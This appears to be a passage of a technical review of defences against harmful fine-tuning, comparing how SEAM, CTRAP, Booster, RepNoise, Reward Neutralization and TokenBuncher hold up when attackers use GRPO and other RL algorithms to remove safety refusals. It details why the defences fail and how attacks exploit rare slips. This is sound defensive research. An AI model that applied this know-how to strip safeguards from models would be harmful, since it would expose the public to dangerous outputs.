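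*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a similar trap that uses gradients, the directions in which a loss rises fastest. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. Harmful SFT moves along $-g_a$, and a small step in that direction changes the ordinary loss by roughly $-g_a \cdot g_b$ times the size of the step. SEAM trains the model until $g_a$ and $g_b$ point in opposing directions, so each step towards harmful answers raises the ordinary loss. It also makes harmful answers less probable before the attack starts, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more.

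All four defences use harmful answers that someone else has written. Wang and colleagues define the attacker as someone doing SFT, and Booster notes in a footnote that the loss can be more complicated under RL methods such as GRPO.

Harmful RL moves the parameters in a different direction from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The direction depends on the responses the model writes and their scores, and it includes a push against any refusals among them. SEAM's training does not determine whether $g_b \cdot d$ is positive for that direction, so the step may leave ordinary ability intact. Booster and CTRAP have the same gap because they simulate a supervised step. Feng and colleagues explain the failure more loosely, saying that SFT follows a stable path towards fixed answers, which a defender can simulate, whereas the path of RL is harder to predict.

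### Four defences under harmful RL

Feng and colleagues applied each defence to three models and attacked the defended models with four RL algorithms. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show the share of StrongREJECT requests answered harmfully before and after an attack with GRPO. The other two show how much the defence itself degraded the model before any attack.

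| Defence | Harmful before attack | Harmful after attack | GSM8K accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 44.4 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 71.9 | 36.4 | 59.6 |
| CTRAP | 0.0 | 68.7 | 60.2 | 80.0 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 75.6 |

Booster did best, but the attacked model still answered more than half the requests harmfully. The harmful share also varied with the algorithm, from 46% under RLOO to 71% under PPO. Across all three models and four algorithms, no version of these defences kept it below 46%. Feng and colleagues' own defence, TokenBuncher, kept it below 2%.

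The ranking of the defences depends on the benchmark. On HarmBench, CTRAP did best on the same model, at 34.5% compared with 45.0% with no defence. RepNoise left the model slightly more harmful than having no defence did.

The defences delayed the attack, but Feng and colleagues report that the protection was gone within 50 training steps. Their complete attack took less than an hour, so the delay would hardly hinder an attacker.

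The traps also seem not to have triggered properly. A collapsed model should score about 25%, the same as guessing, on WMDP-evil, the test of expert questions with a harmful purpose. After the GRPO attack, the models defended with SEAM and CTRAP both scored 53%, compared with 65% for the undefended model. Some of that 12-point gap may come from damage the defences did before the attack. CTRAP had already cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 57% to 28%.

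A judge that gives no credit for incoherent text rated the attacked CTRAP model's StrongREJECT answers 6.4 out of 10, compared with 9.0 for the undefended model. The lower score could mean that the trap partly worked, or that CTRAP had already made the model worse at everything before the attack.

### A test by a competitor

These results come from researchers promoting a rival defence. They used the same harmful requests for every method and ran the older defences at their default settings, which their developers had mostly chosen for other models.

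The side effects suggest that those settings were a poor fit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 24% to 16%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, SEAM cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics by more than half and made it refuse about 40% of harmless prompts, even before any attack.

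The comparison shows that the four defences fail without further tuning. Better settings might improve them, but they failed so consistently across models and algorithms that tuning alone seems unlikely to make all four effective.

The comparison also includes only RL attacks. Showing that RL is the problem would require testing the same protected models with a supervised attack. Without that test, a badly set up defence looks the same as one that RL has defeated.

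### The same defences under heavier supervised attacks

There is good reason to doubt that RepNoise and Booster fail because of anything specific to RL. Yi and colleagues attacked protected versions of Gemma2-9B with increasing numbers of harmful request-and-answer pairs. The table shows the percentage of requests and responses that a moderation model classified as harmful.

| Defence | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples |
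|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 65.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 62.6 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 66.9 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 11.3 |

With 500 examples, RepNoise and Booster made practically no difference. In a separate run on Llama-2-7B, Yi and colleagues found that RepNoise slowed the attack at first, but the model had caught up with an undefended one after about 400 steps. They argue that removing selected harmful knowledge cannot work for long, because the model keeps its general ability to learn and soon relearns the pattern.

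Wang and colleagues also found that most earlier defences failed as supervised attacks grew stronger, and they examined the gradients to find out why. In a model protected by RepNoise, the gradients from harmful examples were scattered at random, as intended, but they were not clearly separated from the gradients of ordinary examples. Over many batches the scatter averages out, and the remaining gradient still resembles a useful direction for training. A defence with this weakness would probably fail against any long enough attack, whatever the algorithm.

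CTRAP and SEAM are more informative, because both withstood heavy supervised attacks in their developers' tests. Under the strongest of Wang and colleagues' main attacks, the SEAM model's average on general tests fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of them, while its harm score stayed low. The protection also carried over to new subjects. When they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven, the harm score never rose above 12%, while the undefended model reached about 80%. (The 12% came from the mildest attack, which left the model's ability intact. By the paper's own criterion, that counts as a success for the attacker.)

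If SEAM still works when the subject changes but fails when the training method changes, the method is the more likely cause of the failure. A further experiment by Feng and colleagues supports this. They added SEAM's loss to a model already protected by TokenBuncher, and even a small amount of harmful SFT then badly damaged its mathematical ability. This suggests that SEAM's trap can respond to supervised training in their experiment, but a model protected by TokenBuncher alone also lost ability under this attack, so SEAM may not account for all of the damage.

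The people who designed the defences also ran these tests, and some of the published figures are unreliable. In one of the CTRAP paper's tables, two unrelated defences have identical results in every column, which must be a copying error.

The traps may also fail because the RL updates are too small. SEAM does more damage the further an attacker moves the model, and in Liu and colleagues' measurements harmful RL changed the model's outputs much less than harmful SFT did. An RL attack might therefore remove the refusals before it has moved the model far enough to trigger a collapse. Measuring the angle between the RL updates and the supervised updates that SEAM anticipates would help to separate this explanation from the one based on direction, which cannot be right if the two kinds of update point the same way.

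### T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA

Liu and colleagues included the missing control by testing two more defences against both attacks on Llama-3-8B. One of these, T-Vaccine, is also applied before release. It finds the layers that matter most for safety and disturbs them during safety training, so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance.

When the attacks used the 64 harmful requests from the main experiment, T-Vaccine lowered attack success by 14.7 points after SFT and 6.7 points after RL. On a mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, it lowered attack success by 6.0 points after SFT but raised it by 0.8 points after RL. Liu and colleagues conclude that T-Vaccine gives almost no protection against RL, and that mixing in safe data increases harm.

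The second conclusion rests on a change of 0.8 points, which could easily arise between two training runs with identical settings. The first conclusion is fairer, but T-Vaccine was also a weak defence against SFT. On the 64 requests, a reduction of 14.7 points would lower supervised attack success from 84% to about 70%.

The study's strict threshold for success may also exaggerate the gap. Answers from supervised attacks often include disclaimers and so tend to score closer to the threshold. A defence that made every answer slightly less harmful would therefore push more of these answers below it than answers from reinforcement-learning attacks.

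SafeLoRA works after an attack, on models fine-tuned with LoRA. It projects the parameter changes from training onto a region associated with safety, which removes the parts of the update that lead away from that region. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which changes to project. For this defence, they reported average harm on the five-point scale, which avoids the threshold problem.

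| SafeLoRA on Llama-3-8B | Harm after SFT | Harm after RL | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applied | 4.81 | 4.96 | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Milder version | 4.49 | 4.68 | 65.7% | 79.3% |
| Stricter version | 3.12 | 3.33 | 72.5% | 79.6% |

The stricter version of SafeLoRA lowered harm by 1.69 points after SFT and 1.63 after RL. Because the scale starts at 1, these were 44% and 41% of the largest possible reductions. The difference of 0.06 points hardly supports Liu and colleagues' claim that existing defences weaken significantly against harmful RL, although they count the result as evidence for it. SafeLoRA worked about equally well against both attacks but made neither model safe. Both still scored well above the original model's average of 1.15.

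SafeLoRA also raised the supervised model's accuracy by more than six points, restoring some of what it had lost during SFT. This suggests that part of the parameter change that made the model harmful also made it less accurate. The RL model had lost no accuracy for SafeLoRA to restore.

A hosted service could apply SafeLoRA to every customer's model, but an attacker working on downloaded weights would simply leave it out.

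### Repairing an attacked model

If a reward can remove refusals, reversing it might bring them back. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same 64 requests. The reversed reward worked well on the distilled DeepSeek model, which had little safety training and had not been attacked, but it failed badly on Llama-3-8B after harmful RL.

| Model | Fully harmful answers | Accuracy | Rating of ordinary answers (out of 10) |
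|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, original | 29.1% | 74.3% | 7.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, after reversed reward | 0.4% | 73.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, after harmful RL | 96.9% | 80.9% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, after reversed reward | 96.5% | 52.9% | 2.7 |

These defences probably fail because the attacked model no longer refuses, so there are no refusals to reward. If 97% of its responses get the top harm score, all four responses in a group will do so about 89% of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. In contrast, the DeepSeek model gave fully harmful answers to fewer than a third of requests, which left many safer responses to reward.

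This cannot be the whole explanation, because training would have left the model unchanged if every group had been like that. Instead, accuracy fell by 28 points and the quality of ordinary answers collapsed. Some groups must have contained answers with different rewards, and training on those differences with the reward reversed pushed the model toward something other than refusal.

Training could have gone wrong in two ways in the few groups whose scores did differ. The higher-scoring response may have been a vague or garbled answer that the scorer rated slightly less harmful. Reinforcing such answers would teach the model to write badly without teaching it to refuse. The scores may also have differed only by chance. GRPO magnifies small score differences, so many updates in arbitrary directions could have damaged the model. Reading the responses from the repair run would show whether either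 happened.

The published harm figures are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report that average harm fell from 4.96 to 4.67 after the attempted repair. But if 96.5% of the answers were fully harmful, with a score of 5, the average would be at least about 4.86 even if all the others scored 1. At least one of the two figures, 4.67 or 96.5%, must be wrong. If the average was 4.67, at most 92% of answers were fully harmful, which would still make the repair a failure.

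Liu and colleagues take the contrast between the two models as evidence of a fundamental asymmetry, in which 64 requests can destroy safety but cannot restore it. One failed repair is weak evidence for this, and the two models also differ in their safety training and in how they learned to reason, as well as in whether they had been attacked. A better test would apply the reversed reward to the same model at several points during an attack. If the lack of refusals is the main obstacle, repair should work while the model still sometimes refuses and fail once it almost never does.

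Supervised training on example refusals avoids this obstacle because it can show a model responses that it would no longer write itself. The damage is therefore not necessarily permanent, even though reversing the reward fails to repair it. A provider that kept the original weights can also restore them, so repair matters mainly when the attacked model contains other training that a customer wants to keep.

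## Can a model be trained to leave an attacker nothing to reward?

An attacker's reward can only strengthen responses the model already gives, as was true of the reward Liu and colleagues used to try to repair a model. Harmful RL therefore needs some response that scores higher than a refusal. Reward Neutralization, a defence Cao proposed in May 2025, is meant to remove such responses by training a model to answer every harmful request with much the same short refusal. In Cao's own test, the defence held up well for 200 attack steps. But Cao's formal argument for it leaves out how GRPO treats small differences in score, and nobody else appears to have published a test of it.

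### Rewarding the shortest refusal

A typical refusal also includes advice, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. In Cao's example of an undefended model under attack, this kind of advice was the first step towards compliance.

Reward Neutralization removes this halfway stage before release. The developer trains the model on harmful requests with GRPO, using a reward that is highest for a refusal containing no information. Explanations, technical details and elaborations lower the reward, even in a refusal. If this works, the attacker's scorer receives nearly the same text every time, so the scores within each group match and the advantages become zero.

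Cao trained on each domain of harm separately, using 60 to 80 prompts and at most 120 steps. The defensive reward levelled off after 60 to 80 steps for all three models. Cao expects the short refusals to spread to the rest of each domain, arguing that RL changes the policy as a whole, while SFT only ties particular outputs to particular inputs. The experiment does not test this argument, because it includes no model trained on the same refusals with SFT. That comparison would have been easy, since one sentence could serve as the example answer to every prompt.

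### Two hundred steps of attack

Cao then attacked the defended models with GRPO and measured harm on 20 new requests in each of two domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The paper does not make clear whether the attack also trained on those requests. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the last row gives the scores of the undefended models.

| Attack steps | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
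|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 200, undefended | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

No defended model scored above 2, whereas two of the three undefended ones had passed 8 by step 50.

The defence worked best on Ministral-8B, the model that had lost its safety fastest when undefended. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less reassuring because its score was still rising when the test ended. The undefended version passed a score of 2.0 between steps 20 and 50, so the defence may have slowed the attack by a factor of four to ten without stopping it. A longer run would show whether the defence stops the attack or only slows it.

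An average score of 2 can also hide serious failures. In Cao's published examples, a refusal with harmless tips scores 2 and a set of instructions scores 9. A model could therefore average 2 by adding harmless tips to every refusal, or by giving full instructions for about two in nine requests and flatly refusing the rest. Cao does not report how the scores were distributed.

### Why low scores are not enough

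Cao expresses the aim of the defence as a condition on the defended model $\pi$. For every harmful request $x$ and every attack reward $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \approx \text{constant (low)}$$

The left side is the average score of the model's responses to one request. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold for every reward, because a scorer that gave ten points to any text would produce an average of ten. The model would also learn nothing from such a scorer, since every advantage would be zero. The average alone therefore does not show whether a reward is dangerous.

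Suppose that one model scores 0.1 on every response, while another has a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Both average 0.1. The first gives GRPO nothing to learn from because its scores never differ, but the second produces mixed scores in about 34% of groups of four responses.

Making the scores smaller does not help either, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. The table shows the advantage of the only response in a group of four that scores above 0.

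| Scores in the group | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.0075 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all but one of the responses in a GRPO group score 0, cutting the remaining response's score from 1 to 0.01 doesn't change the update, but cutting it to 0 removes the training signal. The small constant that prevents division by zero matters only when the differences between scores are about as small as the constant. Cao's simplified formula for the GRPO update similarly compares responses in pairs and depends only on which one scored higher, not by how much. A defence against GRPO therefore has to make the scores equal, which requires responses that the scorer can hardly tell apart.

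Cao's claim is more plausible for algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient, which sets the direction and strength of an update:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the average reward for prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in its parameters. When the reward barely varies, the gradient nearly vanishes, even if the average is low. Razin and colleagues found that three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined contained many prompts with low, nearly uniform rewards, and that RL did little to improve the responses to them. They expect this problem when training is meant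 to reverse a model's existing behavior, as harmful RL is.

A low average also limits how much the reward can vary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.01, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.1. Low scores should therefore weaken an attack that does not divide the reward by its standard deviation, much as Cao argues. RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, both skip this division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two differ only by a constant factor.

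Even then, the protection may be weaker than the theorem suggests. Most training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. Razin and colleagues argue that prompts with nearly uniform rewards still have little effect, because other prompts in the batch dominate the update. But that argument does not apply if every prompt in the batch is a harmful request with nearly uniform rewards. Cao's claim that the defence works against all RL algorithms is also untested, since the experiment used only GRPO.

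### How rare a slip has to be

Since low scores do not stop GRPO, the defence depends on how rarely the model gives anything other than its short refusal. If it slips once in 1,000 responses, an attack that samples 10,000 will almost certainly include a slip. The chance falls to 63% if the model slips once in 10,000 responses, and to 1% if it slips once in a million. One slip need not undo the defence, because a single update changes the model only slightly, but that update makes the next slip more likely. GRPO also rewards each slip at full strength, even if the response is only slightly less complete a refusal than usual.

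The division also gives extra weight to rare successes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this weight for large groups and all-or-nothing rewards. A small improvement on a prompt where the model succeeds with probability $p$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker counts compliance as success, and a well-defended model rarely complies, so the attacker's training falls in the range where the weight is greatest. The effect is weaker in small groups, because most of them would contain no success.

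Before TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues tried a simpler defence that directly reduced the model's uncertainty on harmful requests. It failed because, in rare cases, the model still gave harmful responses to unfamiliar requests, and the attack reinforced those responses. Reward Neutralization faces the same risk with any request that its 60 to 80 training prompts do not prepare the model for.

Cao's 20 test requests per domain are far too few to measure slips this rare. A model that refused all 20 could still comply with up to 14% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. The attack is a more sensitive test, because it samples thousands of responses and amplifies any that score higher. Ministral-8B's zeros throughout the attack are the best evidence for the defence, because they suggest that slips were extremely rare or absent. The small rises in the other two models suggest that they produced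 some slips for the attack to reinforce.

### When the scores differ only by chance

An automated judge may give slightly different scores to two refusals that differ by one word. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it will magnify the gap even if neither refusal is more harmful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a noisy reward, leaving out this division made a model's answers better and more varied. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that if the variance of the scores falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, the minimum error in GRPO's update grows tenfold.

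Noise is better for the defender than a real signal because it pushes the model in arbitrary directions rather than consistently towards compliance, but it can still damage the model. In one response Cao published, a defended model that had been through 185 attack steps answered a request about making a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved."

Cao describes the defended models as shifting towards concise refusals, but this response is not a refusal. If the attack had received no signal, the model should still have given the short refusal it had learned. Magnified noise could explain the change, but the undefended model's response at the same step was also garbled, so the training may have damaged both models. In either case, the harm score is low because the model has stopped making sense. The attacker still gets no useful help with the request, but the defence would be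 working by letting the model break rather than by leaving the reward with no effect.

### Costs and missing tests

Cao does not report how the defence affects mathematics, general knowledge or responses to harmless requests. Harmless requests are the main concern, because the two protected domains border on ordinary chemistry and computer security. A model trained to answer questions on dangerous subjects as briefly as possible may also give overly short answers to a chemistry student or a network administrator. Older defences such as RepNoise had large side effects of this kind.

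The closest available measurement of side effects comes from Liu and colleagues' reversed reward, which made a distilled DeepSeek model's ordinary answers somewhat worse. That reward did not favour short refusals as Cao's does, so the side effects of Cao's could be larger or smaller. Favouring short refusals also discourages ones that explain a danger or point someone towards legitimate help.

A developer would also have to repeat the training for every kind of harm. Cao attacked the models only in the domains the defence covered, so it is unclear whether short refusals about biochemical hazards would survive harmful RL on another subject. They might not, because training GPT-OSS-20B on one disinformation request weakened its refusals of almost every kind. None of Cao's three models is a reasoning model. A reasoning model writes a different chain of thought each time, which could make its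 final refusals harder to keep uniform.

The defence has no obvious way to stop harmful SFT, in which the answers come from outside the model. Razin and colleagues note that the gradient in SFT need not vanish when a model's own responses all earn the same reward. Cao's claim to cover preference-based methods such as DPO is doubtful, because DPO can also use answers that the defended model did not write.

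Cao, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint alone. It has no limitations section and reports no repeated runs. Cao calls the results the "first constructive proof" that a robust defence is possible, which is too strong a claim for one experiment, but also says the method may not stop every RL attack.

Later work has largely overlooked Reward Neutralization. In *Bait*, Huang and colleagues cite Cao's paper for the attack and call defences "still underexplored". Feng and colleagues describe TokenBuncher as the first effective defence against harmful RL, but they compared it with four older defences and not with Reward Neutralization. Both defences have been tried on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, so comparing them directly under the same attack and with the same independent judge should be fairly easy.

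## Can limiting response entropy stop harmful reinforcement learning?

Limiting response entropy can stop harmful reinforcement learning (RL), according to tests by Feng and colleagues, who developed the TokenBuncher defence and are due to present it at the CCS computer security conference in November 2026. TokenBuncher trains a model to respond to harmful requests with almost no variation. After harmful RL, the three main protected models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of test requests. The defence itself reduced their ordinary ability only slightly. However, much of the protection comes from a second mechanism that the theory about entropy does not cover. Attacks using requests unlike the defender's own data partly succeeded, and no independent group appears to have published a test of the defence.

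### Losing variety on purpose

Low entropy is usually a problem in reinforcement learning. Training concentrates probability on the responses that score well, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Researchers call the end of this process entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy eventually collapsed in every model in its mathematics experiments, although the initial entropy and the speed of collapse varied with the model's size, its pre-training and the data.

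Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics for 1,000 steps: accuracy rose as entropy fell. They concluded that RL improves a model by reducing its entropy, and proposed reducing the entropy of its responses to harmful requests in advance, while it still refuses them. An attacker would then start with a model whose exploration on those requests had already collapsed.

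### A limit on the gradient

Their theorem limits the size of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective (the average score minus any KL penalty) and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the model's responses to the attacker's requests. The constant $C$ depends mainly on the largest possible score and on how strongly the parameters affect the outputs.

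The proof treats each possible response to a request as a single choice $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$. Reinforcing a response raises its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, and lowers the logits of the alternatives. If the model was already certain of that response, there is nothing left to raise. Averaged over the responses the model writes, the squared size of this change is

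$$1 - \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

This is also the probability that two responses drawn independently will differ. The gradient with respect to the logits can be no larger than the square root of this probability times the largest possible score. The proof then shows that the probability is at most $1 - e^{-H}$, and therefore at most the entropy $H$. The last step extends the limit to the gradient with respect to the parameters.

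In a simplified example of an attack, the model has one way of refusing and one way of complying. It complies with probability $p$, and the scorer gives 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. The table shows the gradient at the logits with $C$ set to 1.

| Probability of complying | Entropy | Groups of four with both responses | Limit on the gradient | Actual gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.35 |
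| 0.01 | 0.056 | 3.9% | 0.24 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.04% | 0.032 | 0.00014 |

At the lowest probability, only about one group in 2,500 contains both a refusal and a compliant response. The gradient also shrinks much faster than the theorem requires.

This argument is stronger than Cao's argument for Reward Neutralization, which relied on low scores that GRPO can magnify. No advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73, so the proof also covers GRPO if that number is used as the largest possible score. The defender also doesn't have to guess what the attacker's scorer will reward. Even if a noisy scorer gives four identical responses different scores, they produce no training signal, because their advantages add up to zero and apply to the same tokens.

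Similar bounds exist for ordinary training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work showing that policy entropy limits the size of the gradient, and treats this limit as an obstacle to further learning. TokenBuncher creates this obstacle on purpose for one set of prompts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem uses the entropy of the whole response, whereas TokenBuncher reduces the average entropy per token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also defines policy entropy as a per-token average, so the choice is not unusual. But the two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a model chooses between "Sorry" and "Sure" with equal probability and then writes 49 more tokens, each with probability 1. Its average entropy is 0.69/50, or about 0.014, yet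 it complies half the time and gives GRPO nearly as much to learn from as possible.

Research on reasoning suggests this concern is realistic. *R^3* (2026) summarises findings that a few high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately affect how varied a model's reasoning is. Whether a model refuses or complies could depend on such a token.

Response length also matters because the theorem gives no useful limit once a response's total entropy exceeds 1. A 300-token response with an average entropy of 0.1 per token has a total of about 30. The theory therefore suits short, fixed refusals much better than long answers or chains of thought.

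The bound applies to the model before each update. If small updates make compliance gradually more likely, entropy rises and the bound loosens. The theorem therefore explains why an attack should start slowly, but does not show that it will fail.

The bound also limits only the gradient, not the optimiser's step. As with Reward Neutralization, an optimiser such as Adam may cancel much of the effect by rescaling small gradients when every prompt in the batch is a harmful request. The attacks on TokenBuncher used such an optimiser, so the experiments tested the defence with this rescaling included.

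### Entropy can rise during an attack

Liu and colleagues measured higher entropy after harmful RL than before it, which seems to conflict with the idea that RL uses up entropy. But the theorem requires only that entropy be low when the attack begins, not that it fall during training.

Harmful RL also starts from less varied responses than mathematics training does. It replaces formulaic refusals with varied answers, whereas mathematics training narrows down the many ways a model can attempt a problem. In the simplified model, the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying rises from 0.06 at a 1% compliance rate to 0.69 at 50%, then falls back to 0.06 at 99%. Variety among the answers adds further entropy. We would therefore expect a successful attack to raise entropy on harmful prompts, even if training later narrows the answers again.

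The evidence from ordinary training is mixed too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) contrasts the common advice to avoid entropy collapse with several studies in which reducing entropy helped, and raises the question of whether entropy directly affects performance. Feng and colleagues' mathematics run shows only that accuracy and entropy changed together. The case for TokenBuncher depends on the bound and the attack experiments, so it would be no weaker if accuracy and entropy did not generally change together.

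### Reducing entropy directly

The simplest way to apply the idea is direct entropy minimisation, which trains the model to lower the average entropy of its responses to a set of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues tried this first and found that it helped only moderately.

After a GRPO attack, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of StrongREJECT requests with the defence, and 78.6% without it. On HarmBench, the defence lowered the rate only from 45.0% to 40.5%. For Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the StrongREJECT rate from 75.5% to 49.5%.

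In the first ten steps of an attack, most of the protected model's responses received nearly the same low score, as intended, but a noticeable minority scored as harmful. The attack then reinforced these harmful responses, which the model had given to unfamiliar requests.

### Making certainty the reward

TokenBuncher replaces direct minimisation with reinforcement learning. The developer samples several responses to each harmful request and gives each one a reward equal to its negative average entropy:

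$$R(q, y) = -\bar H(y \mid q)$$

Feng and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 10,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 800 ordinary questions. For harmful requests, the reward was higher the more certain the model was while writing its response. For ordinary questions, the reward was the negative KL divergence from the original model, which discouraged any change.

Suppose that three of four responses are stock refusals with an average entropy of 0.1, and the fourth is an unusual response with an average entropy of 0.5. The rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of about 0.58 and the unusual response an advantage of about −1.73. Magnifying the rare response's advantage helps the defender suppress a rare failure to refuse, just as it helps an attacker reinforce a rare success.

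Feng and colleagues credit the improvement to exploration, because online RL samples many responses and so encounters rare cases. But direct minimisation also uses responses that the model writes. The improvement may also come from how each method treats a rare compliant response. Direct minimisation makes the model more certain of each token in that response, including the harmful ones. Online RL uses the reward to compare the whole response with the others, and makes it less likely if the model was less certain when writing it.

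This reward doesn't measure harm, so a compliant answer would earn as much as an equally certain refusal. The method therefore relies on the model already refusing most of the time, and on its refusals being more predictable than its harmful answers.

### Noise beneath the refusal

Even a model that almost always refuses gives some of its unlikely responses a higher probability than others. Suppose it gives the opening of a refusal 99% probability, "Sure" 0.8%, and all other tokens together 0.2%. If an attack removes the refusal and leaves the other proportions unchanged, the probability of "Sure" rises to 80%. Feng and colleagues found this kind of ranking in the model protected by direct minimisation, and saw the low-probability tokens become more likely after a few steps of attack.

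The proposed solution is the Token Noiser, a separate training objective for harmful requests. At each position, it sets a target probability of 99% for the refusal token and divides the remaining 1% among all the other tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each of the others, including "Sure", gets about one ten-millionth on average. If an attack then suppresses the refusal, a random token will probably replace it, and the text turns to nonsense.

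The random shares change at every step, so over many steps they average out to an equal share for every token. The averaged target is the same as in label smoothing, an older technique for making classifiers less confident. The protection therefore probably comes from flattening the model's preferences among the alternatives rather than from any particular pattern of noise.

This works against the goal of low entropy. A distribution with 99% on one token and 1% spread evenly over 100,000 others has an entropy of about 0.17. Over a 20-token refusal that adds up to 3.4, too high for the theorem to give any useful limit. About 18% of such refusals would contain at least one stray token. A model that fully met the Token Noiser's target would therefore still produce varied responses under attack, but most of the variation would be nonsense.

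Too much randomness can also hinder training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion" in ordinary RL, in which uncontrolled variation weakens the learning signal. TokenBuncher may hinder attacks through both too little and too much randomness, leaving an attacker with little variation to reward at first and mostly useless variation once the attack starts to have an effect.

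Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are not fully aligned. They use only the entropy reward for the first eighth of the defensive training, to establish the refusals, and then alternate between the two objectives at every step. They report that the finished models write normal refusals. They do not report the models' entropy on harmful requests, which the theorem is about, so it is unclear which mechanism matters more at the start of an attack.

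### What each part contributes

Removing parts of the defence helps to separate their effects. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after a GRPO attack, in per cent.

| Defence | StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.3 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 42.5 | 56.4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| TokenBuncher without Token Noiser | 2.2 | 46.7 | 89.0 | 73.6 | 57.2 |
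| Full TokenBuncher | 0.3 | 8.0 | 68.8 | 54.2 | 45.1 |

Replacing direct minimisation with the entropy reward cut the StrongREJECT rate from 42.5% to 2.2%. The two versions may also have received different amounts of training, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reward matters a great deal.

Without the Token Noiser, the defence worked less well on WMDP-evil than on StrongREJECT. The attacked model gave almost no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, but it got 46.7% of WMDP-evil's expert multiple-choice questions right. It must therefore have answered at least that many, although each came with a stated harmful purpose. Low entropy had kept the model refusing open-ended requests but not multiple-choice ones.

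Adding the Token Noiser lowered the WMDP-evil score after the attack to 8.0%. The fully protected model had scored 8.1% before the attack, so the attack did not raise its score. The 8.0% score is far below guessing, so the model must have failed to choose an answer to most of the questions. Feng and colleagues attribute the score to a collapse of the model's capability, which they intend as a way to make the attacked model useless. The attack did damage the model, whose GSM8K accuracy had been 87.6% beforehand, but the model still solved more than half the MATH problems, so its capability had not collapsed in general.

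The published responses mix refusals with garbled text. In one, the attacked model begins a normal apology and then runs words together with underscores. In another, it writes a broken refusal in Dutch, and in a third, it writes strings of letters and digits. None of these three responses would help an attacker.

### Results under four algorithms

Feng and colleagues attacked three protected models with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The ranges below cover all four algorithms, in per cent.

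| Model and test | Unprotected, after attack | TokenBuncher, after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, StrongREJECT | 68.4–79.2 | 0.0–1.0 |
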